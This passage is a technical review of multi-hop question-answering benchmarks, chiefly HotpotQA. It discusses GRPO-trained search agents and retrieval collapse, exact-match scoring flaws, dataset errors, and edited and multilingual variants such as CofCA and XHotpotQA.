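A question that the model gets right nine times in ten is worth 0.15, and one it gets right once in ten is worth 3.3. The published totals imply that GRASP's correct answers were worth about 1.4 on average on HotpotQA and 2.5 on MuSiQue. However, the weighting undervalues comparison questions. A model with no information about two bands will still answer a yes/no question about them correctly about half the time, so the question is worth only 1, even if the system answers it by reading both articles.

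These results don't include the strongest models of late 2026. Those models would probably score higher without documents than the models tested, since Calderon and colleagues found that thinking helps models recall stored facts that they can't otherwise produce. Documents would then improve their scores even less.

### What trained search agents learn

Han, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Can David Beat Goliath?*, looked at what small agents learn when training rewards their answers. Their training method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same question several times and scores each attempt against the others:

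$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s},$$

where $R_i$ is the attempt's reward, and $\bar{R}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes attempts with a positive score more likely and those with a negative score less likely. If all six attempts at a question fail, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing. Suppose instead that one attempt gets the answer from memory and five attempts search but miss it. The attempt from memory scores about 2.2 and each of the others about −0.4, so the model learns to stop searching. Han and colleagues call this retrieval collapse.

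The models had 1.5 billion parameters and were trained with 144 attempts per update, about a twentieth of the 3,072 used for an earlier method, Tree-GRPO. The new method, DAVID-GRPO, starts training with four examples of successful searching and bases half of the reward on the share of needed documents that the agent finds. The table also includes Tree-GRPO, which rewards only answers; StepSearch, which rewards search results that resemble the marked evidence; and a version of Search-R1 that also rewards finding the document with the answer. The last column counts the answers that another model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded as correct.

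| Method | Searches per question | Found both gold documents | EM | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-GRPO | 0.00 | 0% | 12.9 | 21.1 |
| StepSearch | 1.12 | 13.8% | 11.9 | 21.9 |
| Search-R1-v0.3 | 0.53 | 6.7% | 19.0 | 31.4 |
| DAVID-GRPO | 3.05 | 31.6% | 24.8 | 40.6 |

When Han and colleagues split the results by question type, Tree-GRPO did well on comparison questions but had the second-lowest score on bridge questions. DAVID-GRPO led on both. Tree-GRPO never searched, so its comparison answers came from memory or guessing. Coin flips on the comparison questions could add up to 10 points to the overall score, and Tree-GRPO's overall score was 12.9. These results therefore don't show that it can compare facts, or that it can't join them, since it never had the documents to join.

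Search-R1-v0.3 found both gold documents for only 6.7% of the questions but answered 19.0% of the questions correctly. It therefore answered at least 12.3% of the questions correctly without finding both documents.

The small training budget put these rival methods at a disadvantage. With 3,072 attempts per update, Tree-GRPO scored 29.5 on HotpotQA and learned to search once per question. Plain GRPO with the same budget still ended up making no searches and scored 14.6, so a larger budget doesn't reliably prevent this collapse when only the answer earns a reward.

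HotpotQA scores also miss much of the benefit of searching. Han and colleagues tested the agents on multi-hop questions from AntiLeakBench, which concern facts newer than the models' training data. DAVID-GRPO beat Search-R1-v0.3 by almost 20 points on these questions (36.3 to 16.7), compared with under 6 points on HotpotQA.

Stronger systems also have more trouble finding evidence for bridge questions than for comparison questions. *PRISM* (2025), which describes a retrieval system run by language-model agents, reports that bridge questions made up 90.4% of the HotpotQA questions for which the system missed some evidence, and 83.8% of those where its answer didn't match the reference. Bridge questions are 80% of the development set, and if the questions tested had the same mixture, a bridge question was about 2.4 times as likely as a comparison question to end with missing evidence, but only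 1.3 times as likely to end with a mismatched answer.

Finding the documents isn't enough for a small model, however. On three-hop MuSiQue questions, a DAVID-GRPO agent scored 3.2 EM. Adding the document with the answer to its search results left the score unchanged, but replacing another result with that document raised it to 8.2. The agent apparently had trouble picking the right facts out of a longer text. In larger models, reasoning can be the main weakness even when the search works. Jenkins and colleagues read 50 of GRASP's wrong answers on MuSiQue and attributed 8 to the search, 13 to the plan, 23 to misjudging adequate evidence, and 6 to the dataset. They didn't do the same for HotpotQA.

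A high score on HotpotQA also doesn't show that an agent can carry out a long search. In *LAKEQA*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test in which an agent has to find an average of 13 documents among about 40 million files from Wikipedia and US government data. For one question, the agent has to start from a Brooklyn neighbourhood and use school locations, class sizes and records of violent incidents to identify a single school. GPT-5.2 matched the reference answer on 18.37% of questions. The models failed mostly because they never found or opened the documents they needed.

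### Whether HotpotQA is nearly solved

Jenkins and colleagues write that researchers increasingly see HotpotQA as nearly solved, because its questions contain shortcuts and models can easily answer them from memory. Yet the best exact-match score in their own test was 67.8. Much of the gap between that score and 100 comes from the scoring and the questions.

Wording is the largest source of lost points. One HotpotQA question asks which actress Ethel Houbiers dubs into French. The reference answer is "Salma Hayek Pinault", so "Salma Hayek" gets no credit under exact match. GRASP's F1 on HotpotQA was 77.2, so the answers without an exact match still had an average F1 of about 38. Some of these answers are correct but worded differently, and others only share a word with the reference.

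The judge in the study by Han and colleagues gives a better idea of how much exact match lowers scores. It accepted 40.6% of DAVID-GRPO's answers, 15.8 points more than exact match did, and between 8 and 12 points more for the other methods. Its scores also reversed the order of Tree-GRPO and StepSearch on HotpotQA, so a one-point gap between two systems may reflect only how they phrase their answers. Wording should matter less for comparison questions, because their short answers leave little room for variation.

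Flawed questions also account for some of the errors. Vendrow and colleagues, who threw out 66 of 250 HotpotQA questions as flawed, tested 24 models that were given the paragraphs. They had GPT-4o accept any answer equivalent to the reference, so "Salma Hayek" would count. Flawed questions and wrong labels still caused 91% of the remaining errors. On the 184 questions they kept, the average model made 2.3 mistakes, and OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet made none.

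These figures imply that the average model originally missed about 26 of the 250 questions, and that about 24 of those misses were due to flaws in the dataset. The audit found 72 flawed questions, so the models still gave the reference answer to most of them. A model loses a point on an ambiguous question only if it reads the question differently from the person who wrote it.

Vendrow and colleagues don't separately count outdated answers, such as the one about Buddy Hield's team. Such answers should matter little when a system reads the dataset's paragraphs, unless it answers from memory instead of the old text. Jenkins and colleagues saw GRASP's agents override the evidence in this way on MuSiQue.

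No single study sorts one system's errors by cause, but these results allow a rough estimate of why GRASP missed 37 points on HotpotQA. If GRASP lost as many points to wording as DAVID-GRPO did, that explains about 16. Flawed questions would explain another 9 or 10 if they did as much harm as in the audit. That leaves about 11 points for real failures to find or combine facts. This figure could be several points too high or too low, because a stronger model might lose fewer points to wording and a lenient judge might accept some wrong answers.

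It is therefore fair to call HotpotQA "nearly solved" when the paragraphs are supplied, since good models of early 2025 already made almost no genuine mistakes in reading them. The label is less clearly true when a system has to find the paragraphs. In both cases, it doesn't mean that the models answer by joining two facts, because many of the questions never required that.

### Edited and translated versions

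For *CofCA*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) changed the facts in 300 Wikipedia passages to make memory less useful while keeping the form of the task. They had a language model replace the names, key phrases and some other words, then translated the text into Chinese and back to change its wording. People checked the results. GPT-4 wrote a two-hop, a three-hop and a four-hop question for each passage, along with the sub-questions that lead to the answer.

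GPT-4 scored 69.9 EM on ordinary HotpotQA questions and 53.1 on the new two-hop questions. The difference overstates the role of memory, because the two sets contain different questions by different writers. Wu and colleagues also ran a closer comparison, in which they edited another 300 passages taken from HotpotQA itself:

| Model | Original | Names and phrases replaced | Also reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
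| o1-preview | 78.35 | 71.55 | 68.18 |
| GPT-4 | 71.35 | 65.62 | 63.49 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.58 | 60.74 | 57.94 |

Here GPT-4 lost 7.9 points instead of 16.8, and the six models tested lost between 6.6 and 10.2. Even these losses may exaggerate the effect of memory. Replacing the names should have removed most of the help from remembered facts, yet the models lost another 2 to 3 points when the text was reworded. Clumsy translation probably caused part of that loss, and the first round of edits may also have damaged the passages. Like Gemini 2.5 Pro in the study by Yun and colleagues, these models kept most of their score when they had to rely on the text.

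The edited passages also make the sub-questions more informative, because a model can't recall an invented fact from memory. On the two-hop questions, GPT-4 answered the whole question and both parts correctly 36.3% of the time. In another 8.0% of cases, it got the whole question right but missed at least one part. So 18% of its correct answers came without both parts correct, compared with 57% for GPT-3.5. In some of these cases the model took a shortcut within the passage, and in others its sub-answers were right but worded differently from the expected answers. The compositionality gap was 25% for GPT-4 and 18% for o1-preview. Supplying the sub-questions in the prompt raised GPT-4's EM from 43.8 to 53.2, which suggests that working out the steps was part of the difficulty.

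*REALHOP* (2026) inserts invented evidence into existing passages instead of rewriting whole passages. The answers are new names that appear nowhere in the original text, so a model can't get them from memory or from the rest of the passage. An insertion can cause errors if it changes what a later phrase like "this company" refers to. In a version that also rewrote the sentences around each insertion, reviewers accepted all 50 items they checked, after settling one disagreement. In a version that added sentences to MuSiQue passages without changing the surrounding text, a check found two of these reference errors.

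XHotpotQA, by Barati and colleagues, presents HotpotQA's facts in multiple languages. Each question and its answer are in one of 24 languages, and each paragraph is in a randomly chosen language. The two gold paragraphs are in different languages for 95.6% of the development questions, so answering a question in Portuguese might require combining a Swedish paragraph with a Dutch one.

The models did poorly even when given only the marked sentences and one worked example. GPT-4o had the best F1, at 50.8, followed by Llama 3.1 405B at 48.3. HotpotQA's 2018 baseline scored 67.0 in English with the same help, though it had been trained on the dataset. Training Llama 3.1 8B on the mixed-language questions raised its F1 from 32.2 to 53.4, but training it only on English HotpotQA lowered it to 28.5.

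Barati and colleagues also found that the three models they analysed scored 10 to 16 points lower when neither gold paragraph was in the question's language than when one was. For a separate model that only had to choose the supporting sentences, the difference was 1.7 points. Mixing languages evidently hurts answering much more than finding the evidence.

These results don't show how much English HotpotQA scores depend on memorization. Translation makes memorized wording less useful, but a model that has memorized where Thom Yorke was born can still use that fact in any language. The translated test adds difficulties, such as a name spelled differently in the question and the paragraph. The published scores also use HotpotQA's original scoring method, which splits answers into words at the spaces. Chinese, Japanese and Thai usually have no spaces between words, so an answer in one of these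 languages tends to count as a single word and can't get partial credit.
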